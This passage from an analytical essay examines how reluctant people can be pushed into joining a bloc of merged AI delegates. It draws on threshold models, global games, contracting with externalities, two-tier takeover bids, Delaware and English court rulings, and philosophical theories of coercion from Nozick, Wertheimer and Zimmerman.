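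In the end, 20 of them are better off than before anyone merged and 80 are worse off. The most reluctant person has gone from 50 to 10.4. If they had held a secret ballot on whether everybody or nobody should merge, and each had voted for what was better for them, they would have rejected the merger by 80 votes to 20. If joining alone had been worth 49 to the second-keenest person instead of 49.5, the ballot would have had the same result, but only one person would have joined.

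Granovetter found the same sensitivity when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If all the thresholds are close to the average, hardly anyone riots. As the standard deviation, a measure of their spread, increases, the number of rioters slowly rises to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2. Chance also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose inhabitants have evenly spread thresholds, just over half will have at most one rioter. Two towns whose residents feel the same about a merger could therefore end up with everybody in one town merged and nobody in the other.

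A person's threshold is the point at which she acts, and she may act without liking the result. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right or even particularly want to do it. None could admit this to the others without losing status, so they went along. People who join a bloc reluctantly may also hide their reluctance, for example because they now depend on the other members. Each could then wrongly believe that the others wanted the bloc.

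Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, so it is hard to predict which kind of crowd one is dealing with. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried this with data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. When his equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those from standard methods that ignored thresholds. When they explained more than half, his predictions were far better. Granovetter warns that this result relied partly on information that nobody could have collected in advance.

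### Choosing without knowing what others will do

If people in case A know all the payoffs exactly, the example doesn't determine whether everybody or nobody will join. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) shows that a little private uncertainty about the payoffs can determine which happens.

In Morris and Shin's main example, many people decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0, and investing pays *θ* − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of others who invest and *θ* measures how good conditions are. If everyone knows that *θ* is, for example, 0.3, then everybody investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. Morris and Shin instead suppose that each person has a private estimate of *θ* with a small error.

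Someone whose estimate is below 0 won't invest, whatever the others do. Someone whose estimate is just above 0 knows that many others probably have estimates below 0 and won't invest, so she stays out too. That gives people with slightly higher estimates a reason to stay out, and so on upwards. Similarly, someone whose estimate is above 1 will invest even if nobody else does, which gives people with estimates just below 1 a reason to invest, and so on downwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at 1/2, so people invest if their estimate is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below, however small the errors in their estimates are.

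People can make the equilibrium choice without working through these steps. A person whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know whether it is high or low compared with other people's, so she considers every share of others investing equally likely. Morris and Shin show that people make the equilibrium choice if they all treat every share as equally likely and choose what is best on that assumption. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* reaches the same rule without assuming this kind of error, as long as people can't perfectly distinguish conditions that are extremely close together.

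If every *m* from 0 to 99 is equally likely, as the rule assumes, the average is 49.5. A person then expects 30.2 from refusing in either case, and 34.95 from joining in case A or 54.75 in case B, so she joins in both. The same reasoning leads everyone to join, which leaves them worse off than if all had refused in case A and better off in case B. The 50 that each would get if all refused enters her calculation as only one of a hundred equally likely possibilities.

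A bloc that is bad for its members can still attract everyone if it does enough harm to people who refuse. In case A, each new member costs outsiders $400. If that loss were $250, joining would pay the same as before, but a person who thought every *m* equally likely would expect about 37.6 from refusing, and she would stay out.

Goldstein and Pauzner apply this approach to banks. In their model, each depositor has slightly inaccurate private information about how well the bank's investments are likely to do, and a run happens whenever the prospects are below a critical level. The run can still be a panic, since over a range of prospects depositors withdraw only because they expect others to. Runs become more likely as the bank pays more to those who withdraw early. If it pays them only what the investment would fetch in an early sale, runs happen only when selling early is best for the depositors.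 If it pays more, some runs destroy investments that were worth keeping. A bank therefore has to weigh the benefits of a higher early payment against the risk of a run, whereas the organiser of a bloc might choose terms in order to start a rush to join.

This theory may not fit the real world well. It assumes that conditions could be so good that joining would be worthwhile even for someone who joined alone, or so bad that it would never be worthwhile. It also depends on people having to guess what others will do. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports the objection that wherever coordination matters, people's dealings tend to produce public information, such as market prices, that they can use to coordinate. A bloc that published its membership every day would also produce such information. Morris and Shin explain that public news can move people more than its content seems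 to justify because each person also learns that everyone else has heard it. If the bloc announced that it had reached 50 members, even people who already knew the number would have a new reason to join.

People could also talk before deciding. In a two-person version of the investment example, Morris and Shin note that honest talk can produce the best outcome if a person who stays out gains nothing when the other invests. If she would gain, she has a reason to recommend investing regardless of what she knows, so the other person can't rely on what she says.

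In case A, the same reasoning makes it easier to trust people who say they will refuse. Someone who secretly planned to join would have no reason to tell others to stay out, because each person who joined would add $100 to her income. People who talked early enough could therefore avoid the trap, unless an organiser offered members of a small bloc better terms than members of a large one. In that case, someone who planned to join would want the bloc to stay small and might lie about refusing.

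### An experiment on tipping

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a determined minority could make real groups switch conventions. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Each person typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched or lost some if they didn't. Participants saw only what they and their partner had typed, and they didn't know their group's size.

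Each group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and kept using a different name. The groups came in pairs, one with a minority of less than 25 per cent and the other with a minority of at least 25 per cent. Where the minority was below 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the last round. Where it was between 25 and 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of them switched. In the group with the largest minority, 31 per cent, everyone did. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

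Centola and colleagues had predicted this from a simple model in which people choose the name that would pay best, given what their recent partners have typed. With a memory of about 12 rounds, the model correctly predicted 80 per cent of participants' choices. It would take a larger minority to sway people with longer memories, though still well under half. Earlier estimates had ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and the researchers don't expect 25 per cent to hold everywhere. Their figure is not a sound basis for predicting when a merger would tip. The tipping points of 40 in case A and 22 in case B come from invented payoffs.

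The experiment is good evidence that people will abandon an arrangement that works for all of them once enough others have, even if nobody threatens them. It is weaker evidence that they would do so when it leaves them worse off. The names were arbitrary, so a group that had switched could earn as much as before, whereas the people in case A end up $10,100 a year poorer. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to old habits could create more resistance. Adding a bias towards the old name to their model only slightly increased the size of the minority needed to overturn that name, but they didn't test this with people.

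They also point out that governments and organisations could use people who hide their loyalties to change how others behave online. A bloc might do this with software. If 41 of the delegates that appeared to have joined in case A were fake, the bloc would not yet have hurt anybody, but everyone who believed the number would think they had a reason to join.

### What joining reveals

Suppose someone joins the bloc in case A when 60 others have. Her choice shows that she prefers 36 to 26, but not whether she prefers either to the 50 she had before, because she can no longer choose it. If everyone joins, the membership list is the same in case A, where all 100 would rather have had no merger, as in case B, where all 100 are glad of it. An empty list doesn't show whether people want the merger either. In case B, people can be stuck at 50 when they could all have 79.5, because nobody wants to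 go first.

It would be more informative to know what a person would have done if refusing still gave her 50. In case A, she would refuse however many others had joined. In case B, if she considers only how many people have joined so far, her answer depends on when she is asked. If she joins when 30 others have, she gets 45, and she would have refused if that still gave her 50. If she joins when 60 others have, she gets 60 and would have joined anyway. Two people with identical preferences can join the same beneficial bloc, one because her alternative got worse and the other because she likes the terms. Someone who foresaw that everyone would join could like the terms from the beginning.

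The third premise of the argument against Ben's consent is that many people will join because refusing is not an acceptable option. A run supports only the weaker claim that they will join because refusing is worse than joining. The last holdout in case A has $10,400 a year, which in many places is not enough to live on. But if every figure in the example were ten times as large, she would have $104,000, and the run would go the same way. Whether refusing is acceptable depends on what a person can do with what she has left, and the difference between the two options doesn't settle that.

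A run also doesn't show whether people joined voluntarily. If acting voluntarily means choosing the best available option, everyone in case A did so, including the 80 people who would have voted against the merger when preferences differed. If it requires an acceptable alternative, the answer may depend on whether the last holdout has $10,400 or $104,000. If people act involuntarily only when someone else deliberately makes their alternatives worse, it is hard to say who did so in case A. Each person who joined cost each outsider $400, but most joined to avoid the same loss. It would be easier to find someone responsible if an organiser had planned the run and profited from it.

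## Can a proposer buy agreement one person at a time?

In case A of the 100-person example, people rushed to merge because they expected others to, and nobody planned it. Instead of waiting for that expectation to form, an organiser who would profit from the bloc can pay a few people to join, which will put pressure on the rest.

### Paying the first forty

Suppose the organiser approaches the 100 people in a fixed order and makes every offer public. Once *m* people have joined, the organiser has to add a sweetener of 20 − 0.5*m* thousand dollars a year to make joining as good as refusing for the next person. The first person needs $20,000 a year, the 21st needs $10,000, and from the 41st on nobody needs anything.

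The 40 sweeteners cost the organiser 410, or $410,000 a year. When everyone has joined, each person gets 39.9 from the bloc instead of the original 50. The organiser can therefore make the 100 people lose a total of 1,010, before counting the sweeteners.

Each offer is enough to persuade someone who expects everyone ahead of her in line to accept and nobody after her to join. If others do join after her, joining becomes even better compared with refusing. The first person's 20 covers her loss even if nobody follows. The second person can see this, so she expects the first to join, and the same reasoning applies to each person after her.

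| Place in line | Sweetener | Final income |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 59.9 |
| 11th | 15 | 54.9 |
| 21st | 10 | 49.9 |
| 31st | 5 | 44.9 |
| 41st to 100th | 0 | 39.9 |

The first 20 people end up better off than before anyone merged, and the other 80 end up worse off. The organiser treats some people well so that it can treat the others badly, a strategy economists call divide and conquer.

The same strategy can also start a bloc that is good for everyone, so the use of sweeteners does not by itself show that a bloc is bad for its members. In case B, where members gain much more from one another, the sweeteners stop after the 23rd person and cost 232.3 in total, and the 100 people gain 2,950. *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) lists later research on related problems, including how to subsidise participation, raise funds from investors and price a product that becomes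 more useful as more people buy it.

### Why talking to each other may not help

The people in case A may not be able to defeat the organiser by agreeing to refuse. Genicot and Ray (2006), in *Contracts and externalities*, studied a model in which one proposer offers contracts to several people, and those who haven't signed do better the more of them there are. The proposer wins even though Genicot and Ray assume that these people never fail to coordinate, which rules out the kind of panic that causes a bank run.

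If the proposer can approach each person only once, the model has a single equilibrium, with two phases. The proposer first makes simultaneous offers to some people, on good terms that vary from person to person. It then approaches the rest one at a time, and its offers drop sharply, to nearly the lowest amount anyone could ever get by refusing.

The 100-person example shows why the later offers can be so much worse. Suppose 40 people have joined and the organiser asks the remaining 60, one at a time, for an entry fee. The 41st person knows that if she refuses, the organiser will still sign up the 59 people after her, because each of them will also do better inside. She would then have 10.4 as the only person outside, compared with 39.9 inside, so she will pay any fee below 29.5. The same is true of everyone after her, so the organiser can collect nearly 1,770 from these 60 people, more than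 four times what it paid the first 40.

Letting people coordinate can even make them cheaper to win over. Suppose 26 people have joined and the organiser charges no fees. The other 74 each get 39.6 if they all stay out and 39.9 if they all join, so if they talk it over, they will agree to join. The organiser can therefore stop paying sweeteners after the 26th person instead of the 40th, which reduces its costs from 410 to 357.5. Before that point, the group would do better by agreeing to refuse, but the first person in line gains by breaking the agreement.

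People do better if the proposer can return to someone who has refused. Genicot and Ray find many equilibria in this case. In some of them people hold the proposer off for a while, but they always give in eventually. The working-paper version, *Contracts and Externalities* (2003), adds that the longest possible delay grows without limit as people become more patient. Even so, their average payoff over time stays below what they would have had if nobody had signed, and the gap doesn't shrink to zero.

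These results assume that people can coordinate their choices but can't bind one another. If the 100 people had signed a contract early on that fined anyone who joined, the organiser would have had to cover the fines as well. The model also has only one organiser. A rival could bid for the same people, which would give the 41st person another option.

### Where the organiser's profit comes from

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives a general account of when a proposer gains from a deal that makes the group poorer. One party makes public offers to many others, and each person's payoff can depend on who else accepts. The proposer has to leave each person with at least what she would get by refusing while everyone else accepted, which Segal calls her reservation utility. The proposer keeps the rest, so

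proposer's profit = total gains of all parties − sum of reservation utilities.

The proposer can increase its profit by creating more value or by making refusal worse. If what a refuser gets doesn't depend on what others choose, the proposer can only create more value, and Segal proves that it then chooses the outcome with the largest total value. If each acceptance hurts those who refuse, the proposer tends to sign up too many people.

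In case A, if everyone joins, the bloc produces 3,990. A lone refuser would get 10.4, so the reservation utilities add up to 1,040. An organiser who convinced everyone that the others would accept could charge each person 29.5 and keep the difference, 2,950. If nobody joins, people have 5,000 between them, but their reservation utilities also add up to 5,000, so the organiser gets nothing. The organiser would therefore choose to have everyone join, even though this makes the group poorer. Segal assumes that people settle on the equilibrium the proposer likes best, but notes that the general pattern holds if they settle on the one they themselves like best.

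If each acceptance instead helps those who refuse, Segal finds that too few people accept, like the firms in Cournot's model that would rather stay out of a merger. Bloch and Gomes (2006), in *Contracting with externalities and outside options*, reach a similar conclusion for people who form coalitions over time. The outcome may be inefficient if people's outside options depend on what others do. Otherwise it is efficient, as long as people don't fail to coordinate.

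But an efficient outcome doesn't mean that people agreed freely. Segal also considers a proposer who can make its deal with each person depend on how everyone else answers. Such a proposer picks the outcome with the largest total and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest possible treatment. In case A, the organiser could tell all 100 people that nobody has to merge if each of them pays it 39.5 a year, but that if anyone refuses, it will merge the other 99. Each person would rather pay and keep 10.5 than refuse and be left with 10.4. No bloc forms, the total stays at 5,000, and the organiser takes almost four-fifths of it.

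This scheme makes each person's answer decide what happens to everybody, which Segal thinks is implausible in a large group. If each acceptance has a small chance of getting lost in the mail, some will be missing in a large group, and the proposer can no longer make everything depend on one answer. If each of the 100 people had a 1 per cent chance of not replying, at least one reply would be missing 63 per cent of the time. AI delegates that always answer would remove much of this protection.

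### Promising not to deal with a rival

The best-known dispute about buying agreement this way concerns exclusive contracts, in which customers promise not to buy from a seller's competitors. Chicago School scholars, including the judges Richard Posner and Robert Bork, argued that a monopolist couldn't profitably use such contracts just to keep a rival out. Customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains, so it couldn't afford to compensate them for signing.

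Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) showed in *Naked Exclusion* that this argument can fail if a rival needs a minimum number of customers. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them to produce at a competitive cost. Once 86 have signed exclusive contracts with the incumbent, the rival stays away, and the other 14 have to pay the monopoly price too. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, so she may do it for a very small payment.

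The seller can do even better by approaching customers one at a time. In Rasmusen and colleagues' example, monopoly earns the seller 10 per customer and costs each customer 14, and the rival stays out if 90 of the 100 customers sign. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 the seller would earn. But suppose it has already paid 70 customers a total of 980. It can't get that money back, and it can still earn 300 from the remaining 30 if it keeps the rival out. It would therefore be willing to pay the 20 more customers it needs 14 each, or 280.

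The 10 customers just before them can foresee this. They know the seller will succeed whether or not they sign, so they sign without being paid. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the 30, and then to the first 70, because no single refusal will stop the seller. The seller ends up paying nobody, and the customers lose 1,400 between them.

This result depends on the seller making take-it-or-leave-it offers. Rasmusen and colleagues note that if customers could haggle, those whose signatures the seller needed might demand its entire profit. They also expect the seller to arrange the process to suit itself, for example by making offers that expire quickly so that customers can't talk to each other. Making the offer may itself help the seller, because customers know it has no reason to propose such a contract unless it expects enough of them to sign.

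In a 2000 comment on this argument, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed that a seller who must offer every buyer the same terms can exclude a rival only if the buyers fail to coordinate, but a seller who can offer different terms may succeed even if they coordinate. Rasmusen and colleagues (2000) replied that the comment had improved the analysis and that both sides agreed on the main point: buying such promises usually costs too much to be worthwhile, but it can be profitable and harmful under limited conditions.

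Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory in a laboratory, with participants playing the seller and the buyers. When the buyers could communicate, sellers who could make unequal offers were more likely to shut out the rival than those who couldn't. When sellers had to make equal offers, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. The working-paper version (Landeo and Spier 2008) also reports that sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often when the buyers could communicate, and that keeping the offers secret weakened the sellers' position. The groups were small and played for modest sums, but the results match the theory.

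The 100-person example shows why equal offers matter. If the organiser in case A must offer everyone the same sweetener and people can talk, they will turn down anything below 10.1, because they would do better if they all refused. Paying 10.1 to 100 people costs 1,010, which equals their total loss from the bloc, so the organiser would go ahead only if it gained more than the members lost. Segal's 2003 paper on divide and conquer reached a related conclusion. When people are more eager to accept the more others accept, requiring the proposer to treat everyone alike reduces the number of acceptances and typically brings the outcome closer to the efficient one.

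### When the offer removes the alternative

The Chicago argument rests on a wider idea, that if sensible people sign a contract, its existence must make them better off. Genicot (2001) questions this in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, a paper on bonded labour, in which a worker takes a loan from a landlord and has to work for him until it is repaid. She accepts that many poor workers chose this freely and that some went back to it after governments banned it, but argues that the contract may be the reason they had nothing better to choose.

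In Genicot's model, peasants earn wages only in the harvest season and need to borrow to eat for the rest of the year. They have no property to pledge, so a bank can enforce repayment only by threatening never to lend to a defaulter again. That threat is weak if a defaulter can still borrow from a landlord by becoming a bonded labourer. The bank then lends less or nothing, and the landlord can become the peasant's only lender without threatening anyone. If bank loans would be cheaper, a ban on bonded labour can make the peasants better off, though Genicot doesn't claim that it always does.

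A bloc could have the same effect on people trying to cooperate outside it. Suppose Ben and a few other growers share a cold store and can enforce its rules only by expelling members who don't pay. If a bloc with its own cold store admits everyone, expulsion no longer matters much, members stop paying, and the shared store closes. Each grower who then joins the bloc chooses her best remaining option. So a bloc can make refusal worse just by being open to everyone, even if it pays no one to join.

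### A price for the first half and a price for the rest

Some company takeovers create the same kind of pressure. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 each, and a bidder offers 90 a share for 51 per cent of them, on condition that it gets that many. It announces that it will then use its control to buy out the remaining shares at 60. Lawyers call this a two-tier bid. If all the shareholders offer to sell, the bidder buys 51 per cent of each person's shares at 90 and the rest at 60, an average of 75.3 a share.

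A small shareholder who doesn't offer her shares gets 60 each if the bid succeeds. If it fails, the bidder returns any shares offered, so she has 100 a share either way. Unless her shares would decide the outcome, she can't lose by offering them and may gain. All the shareholders reason this way, so they sell shares worth 100 for an average of 75.3. The bidder profits even if it runs the company so badly that each share is worth only 80. In Segal's model, too, takeovers are more likely than they should be when the raider lowers the value of the remaining shares.

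The pressure to sell early comes from the gap between the two prices. If the bidder offered 75.3 for every share, including those it bought after taking control, a shareholder who waited would get the same as everyone else, so she would have no reason to sell early. If enough shareholders refused, they would all keep shares worth 100.

Unlike the organiser in case A, the bidder offers everyone the same terms, but pays the better price only for a limited number of shares. A bloc could copy this without spending any money by promising the first 51 members a high weight in the merged agent's objective and latecomers a lower one. The merged agent would then do more for the early members by doing less for the later ones.

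Lucian Bebchuk, a legal scholar at Harvard, set out a test for this kind of pressure in *The Pressure to Tender* (1987) and a 1988 essay. Shareholders have an undistorted choice if a bid succeeds only when most of them think the price is better than keeping the company independent. Someone who sells in a two-tier bid might only be avoiding the lower price paid to those who hold out, so her sale doesn't show whether she favors the takeover. Bebchuk proposed letting shareholders mark whether they approve of the bid when they offer their shares. The bidder could take control only if a majority approved, and those who disapproved would still get their share of the better price if the bid succeeded.

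Under this rule, all 100 people in case A could ask to join but mark that they disapproved, and the bloc would not form. In case B, they could approve, and the bloc would form. Unlike a membership list, the approvals would show which bloc people wanted.

A majority vote doesn't protect everyone if the organiser can treat people differently. In case A, the organiser could pay 51 people slightly more than 10.1 each, enough to make them prefer having the bloc, for a total of about 515. Once they approved it, the organiser could charge each of the other 49 an entry fee of almost 29.5 and collect about 1,445. A vote stops the whole group from being stampeded, but protecting the minority also requires equal terms.

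### Three courts

Judges have had to decide when pressure of this kind goes too far. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court considered Mesa's bid for the oil company Unocal, of which it already owned about 13 per cent. Mesa offered $54 a share in cash for enough shares to give it a majority. The remaining shareholders would get securities that Mesa also valued at $54 a share but the court regarded as junk bonds. The court described such bids as a classic coercive device that stampedes shareholders into selling, even at a poor price, because they fear what they will get later.

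The court was deciding whether Unocal's directors could resist Mesa's takeover bid. The directors had offered to buy shares from everyone except Mesa, in exchange for debt with a face value of $72 a share, and the court allowed it. Unocal's defence therefore also relied on treating shareholders unequally.

In *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986), a lower Delaware court was more relaxed about pressure. Oak was in financial trouble and asked its bondholders to exchange their bonds. Anyone who accepted also had to agree to remove protections from the old bonds, so those who kept them would have a weaker claim. A bondholder argued that this was coercive. Chancellor William Allen replied that "coercion" has little legal meaning until somebody explains why a particular kind of pressure is wrongful. He asked instead whether the exchange broke the bond contract, including its implied duty of good faith,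 and concluded that it probably didn't, partly because Oak had made all holders the same offer.

The English High Court took a harder line in *Assénagon Asset Management v. Irish Bank Resolution Corporation* (2012). Anglo Irish Bank, which had collapsed in the financial crisis, offered holders of some of its notes 20 cents for each euro they were owed. To accept, they had to vote for a resolution that let the bank buy out everyone else for one cent per €1,000. More than 90 per cent accepted. Assénagon, an investment firm, refused and got €170 for notes with a face value of €17 million. Mr Justice Briggs ruled the vote unlawful. He reasoned that the noteholders had given the majority power to bind the minority so that it could act for the whole class, but the majority had used that power to help the bank intimidate anyone who might refuse.

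The judges disagreed partly because they were answering different legal questions. But Allen and Briggs also differ on the point most relevant to a bloc. Allen accepted an offer that made refusal worse as long as it was open to everyone on equal terms and broke no promise. Anglo Irish also made everyone the same offer, but Briggs found it oppressive because the people who accepted had to help destroy what those who refused still held.

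Suppose a bloc admits Ben's neighbours on equal terms, but only if they tell their delegates to stop buying from anyone outside it. Each neighbour would then do to Ben roughly what the noteholders who accepted did to Assénagon. Neither ruling covers this directly, because bondholders agree in advance that a majority can change some of their terms, but Ben has never given the bloc any power over his orchard. Allen's approach would therefore help him little, since he has no contract with the bloc that it could break. Briggs's objection to making people punish those who refuse applies to Ben more easily, but he would need some other legal basis to rely on it.

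## Is "join or be left behind" a threat or an offer?

Chancellor Allen wouldn't object to pressure on bondholders without an explanation of why it was wrongful. Philosophers have tried to supply one since the late 1960s, mostly by asking whether the person under pressure faces a threat or an offer. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, while a travel agent who provides holidays only to people who pay makes an offer. Both say they will do what you want only if you comply, so their wording can't distinguish a threat from an offer. Scott Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that a drug company could also say "your money or your life" and be offering to save you.

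"Join or be left behind" could be a threat or an offer. Suppose Ben can manage a $36,000 orchard alone as long as his neighbours deal with him as they always have. A bloc could approach him in four ways.

- Plain invitation: the bloc offers Ben a weight of 1/2 in its merged agent, which would give him a $50,000 orchard. If he refuses, he keeps his $36,000 one.
- Side-effect invitation: the merged agent already does most of its business inside the bloc, because it counts the members' interests and not Ben's. This has cut his orchard to $20,000. The bloc offers him a weight of 0.40, which would give him $30,800.
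- Boycott: the members still trade with Ben on the old terms. The bloc offers him the weight of 0.40 and announces that if he refuses, they will all stop, which would cut his orchard to $20,000.
- Closure: the bloc buys the packing house that Ben and other independent growers rely on, and shuts it. This cuts his orchard to $20,000. The bloc then offers him the weight of 0.40.

In every case except the plain invitation, Ben has to choose between joining for $30,800 and staying out with $20,000. If he cares only about the money, he will join and end up $5,200 worse off than when he started.

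### What would normally happen

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) began the modern debate. On his account, someone coerces you into not doing something if they threaten a consequence that would leave you worse off for doing it, you know about the threat, and you hold back partly to avoid the consequence. *Coercion* (2026), a university lecture handout on the essay, gives his example of a person who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." This may silence you, but it isn't coercion, because talking to someone who can't hear you is no worse than keeping quiet.

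Nozick's account oddly implies that the holdout, who suffers most from the threat, isn't coerced by it. If Ben defies the boycott and makes do with $20,000, the bloc has threatened him but hasn't coerced him, since he didn't give in. Kiener reports in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that many philosophers now also use the word for failed attempts. They agree that coercion can raise a question about consent only if it succeeds, because a person who refused hasn't consented to anything.

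Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing what the proposer says will happen with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which later writers call the baseline. A threat would leave you worse off than the baseline, and an offer would leave you better off. If Ben's baseline is $36,000, the boycott is a threat, since refusing would cost him $16,000. If his baseline is $20,000, he loses nothing by refusing, and the same announcement is an offer of $10,800 more. Most of the debate about coercion since 1969 has been over how to choose the baseline.

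"Normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, an owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he won't beat him the next morning if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave or own him. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

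The rule can also favour what usually happens. A dealer who has always sold an addict a dose for $20 now refuses unless the addict also does something unpleasant. We may suppose the dealer ought to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick calls the proposal a threat. The boycott is similar. Even if nobody owes Ben their custom, the members have always traded with him and he wants that to continue, so on Nozick's rule they are threatening him.

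Harry Frankfurt objected to baselines of this kind because they turn an ordinary price rise into a threat. The lecture handout has the same objection, with the example of a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), Zimmerman replies that we should look at what the customer could get without the seller's proposal. If he can buy bread next door, the new price is only unattractive. Similarly, if a bloc of three fruit buyers stops buying from Ben while ten others keep bidding, the bloc has made him a bad proposal, but if it contains all the buyers, he has no one else to sell to.

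Another problem, which the slave example doesn't show, is that what people are used to can change without anybody behaving better. Suppose the bloc has boycotted refusers for twenty years, and Ben's daughter takes over the orchard, which she has only ever known at $20,000. The bloc offers her a weight of 0.40 and says it will go on boycotting her if she refuses. The boycott is now what usually happens. If nobody owes her their trade, what ought to happen doesn't help her either, so both baselines make the proposal an offer. Ben's claim rested on what people were used to, whereas the slave's right not to be beaten is as strong after twenty years as on the first day.

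### Threats and warnings

The side-effect invitation leaves Ben with the same choice as the boycott, but Nozick has a reason to treat them differently. He counts a proposal as a threat only if the proposer would bring about the bad consequence partly because it makes refusing worse. Otherwise the proposer is only giving a warning.

The lecture handout describes Nozick's example of an employer who says he will close the business if the workers vote for a union. If he would prefer to stay open but commits to closing to stop them from voting for it, he is threatening them. If he would rather close than deal with a union, and says so only to inform them, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of influencing the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, since the employer isn't choosing to close in order to pressure anyone.

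A bloc that advertises "join or be left behind" may be telling the truth about how outsiders will fare while also hoping that the truth frightens them, and it is disputed whether that counts as a threat. One way to tell whether Ben has been threatened is to ask whether the bloc would treat him the same way if he could never join. An agent that the nursery shares with Ben's rival Carla would turn him away even if he could never join, because selling him saplings costs Carla more than it earns the nursery. If Carla isn't a member, the nursery only loses profit by turning him away, and most likely does so to make him join.

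In principle, this test distinguishes a boycott from an invitation that leaves Ben behind only as a side effect, but he would need to see the bloc's accounts to apply it. A bloc that wanted to boycott him could claim that it was buying only from its own members because that was cheaper.

### What Ben has a right to

Most later writers start from the test in Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987). A proposal coerces someone only if the proposer threatens to leave that person worse off than they have a right to be, and the person has no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to do something wrong but trivial meets only the first condition.

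On this test, the side-effect invitation doesn't coerce Ben, even if he is destitute, unless he has a right to his neighbours' trade. We don't usually think people have such a right. A customer who moves to a new town doesn't wrong the baker she leaves behind. But the same reasoning seems to excuse the boycott, because each member may stop buying apples from Ben whenever they like.

There are two ways to resist that conclusion. One is to argue that people aren't always allowed to do together what each may do alone. Competition law in many countries, for example, prohibits some agreements between businesses to shut somebody out. The other is to compare the case to blackmail. Kiener gives the example of a person who will report your crimes to the police unless you enrol in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, but using the report to get you into a trial is not, because the two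 have nothing to do with each other. Similarly, the nursery may refuse to sell Ben saplings, but it is less clear that it may use the saplings to get control of his delegate.

The second condition depends on what Ben can do with $20,000. A person whose orchard falls from $360,000 to $200,000 loses far more than he does, but can still reasonably refuse. Kiener adds that under some versions of this test, the person must also have been entitled to give in. You may be entitled to damage a car under a threat to your arm, but not to kill someone under a threat to trample your flowers. If the bloc makes its members boycott the remaining independent growers, Ben might be justified in joining to keep his house, but perhaps not to keep a second tractor.

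Wertheimer didn't think one baseline works for every purpose. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout from the same lecture course, lists three that he considers: what would happen if the proposer did nothing, what morality requires, and how the recipient sees the situation. Suppose someone proposes to rescue a drowning man for $10,000. By the first baseline this is an offer, since the man would otherwise drown, but by the second it is a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him for free. By the third, Ben and his daughter could see the same weight of 0.40 differently, he as a loss from $36,000 and she as a gain over $20,000. Wertheimer also mentions a synagogue that charges non-members so much more that it pays to join, and allows that people can describe such pricing as coercive.

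### Who closed the other doors

David Zimmerman thought it a mistake to build rights into the definition of coercion. People argue about whether employers coerce workers because they think coercion would count against capitalism. If we first have to settle whether employers are acting within their rights, he wrote, nobody will care whether they coerce anyone by the time we can say. He wanted an account that explains what is bad about coercion in terms of lost freedom and that covers offers as well as threats.

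Zimmerman argues that an offer coerces when the recipient would strongly prefer a different starting point, that starting point is feasible, and the proposer actively prevents the recipient from reaching it. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on the island where the factory is, and offers him a terrible job there as the alternative to starving. Another owner on the island, whose jobs are just as bad, finds the man and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

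The closure fits this account well. Ben would much prefer to be back at $36,000, which was possible until the bloc recently took that option away. It doesn't matter that the bloc never mentioned any punishment for refusing. If a second bloc, from the next valley, now offered Ben the same weight of 0.40, he would face the same choice, but the second bloc would be in the position of the other factory owner.

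Zimmerman was unsure whether the proposer must also intend to weaken the other person for an offer to be coercive. He compared two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession if he informs on his accomplices. One believes she can prove trafficking and thinks of the deal only later. The other has a weak case and brings the serious charge to frighten him into the deal. Zimmerman's intuition was that only the second prosecutor makes a coercive offer. By the same standard, a bloc's offer would be coercive if it shut the packing house to bring the growers in, but not if it did so because the house was losing money.

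The side-effect invitation is harder to classify. Zimmerman thought that someone who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then sells it at an outrageous price coerces his customers, whereas someone who happens to own the last penicillin after an accident only exploits them. A merger of all the local fruit buyers somewhat resembles the first case, since the buyers themselves removed the competition for Ben's apples. But if they just stop offering him loans and good terms, they may only have stopped helping him. Zimmerman faced the same difficulty with a case in Youngstown, Ohio, where workers tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing, but nobody would lend them the money. He left open whether the lenders had prevented the workers from running the plant or had only failed to help.

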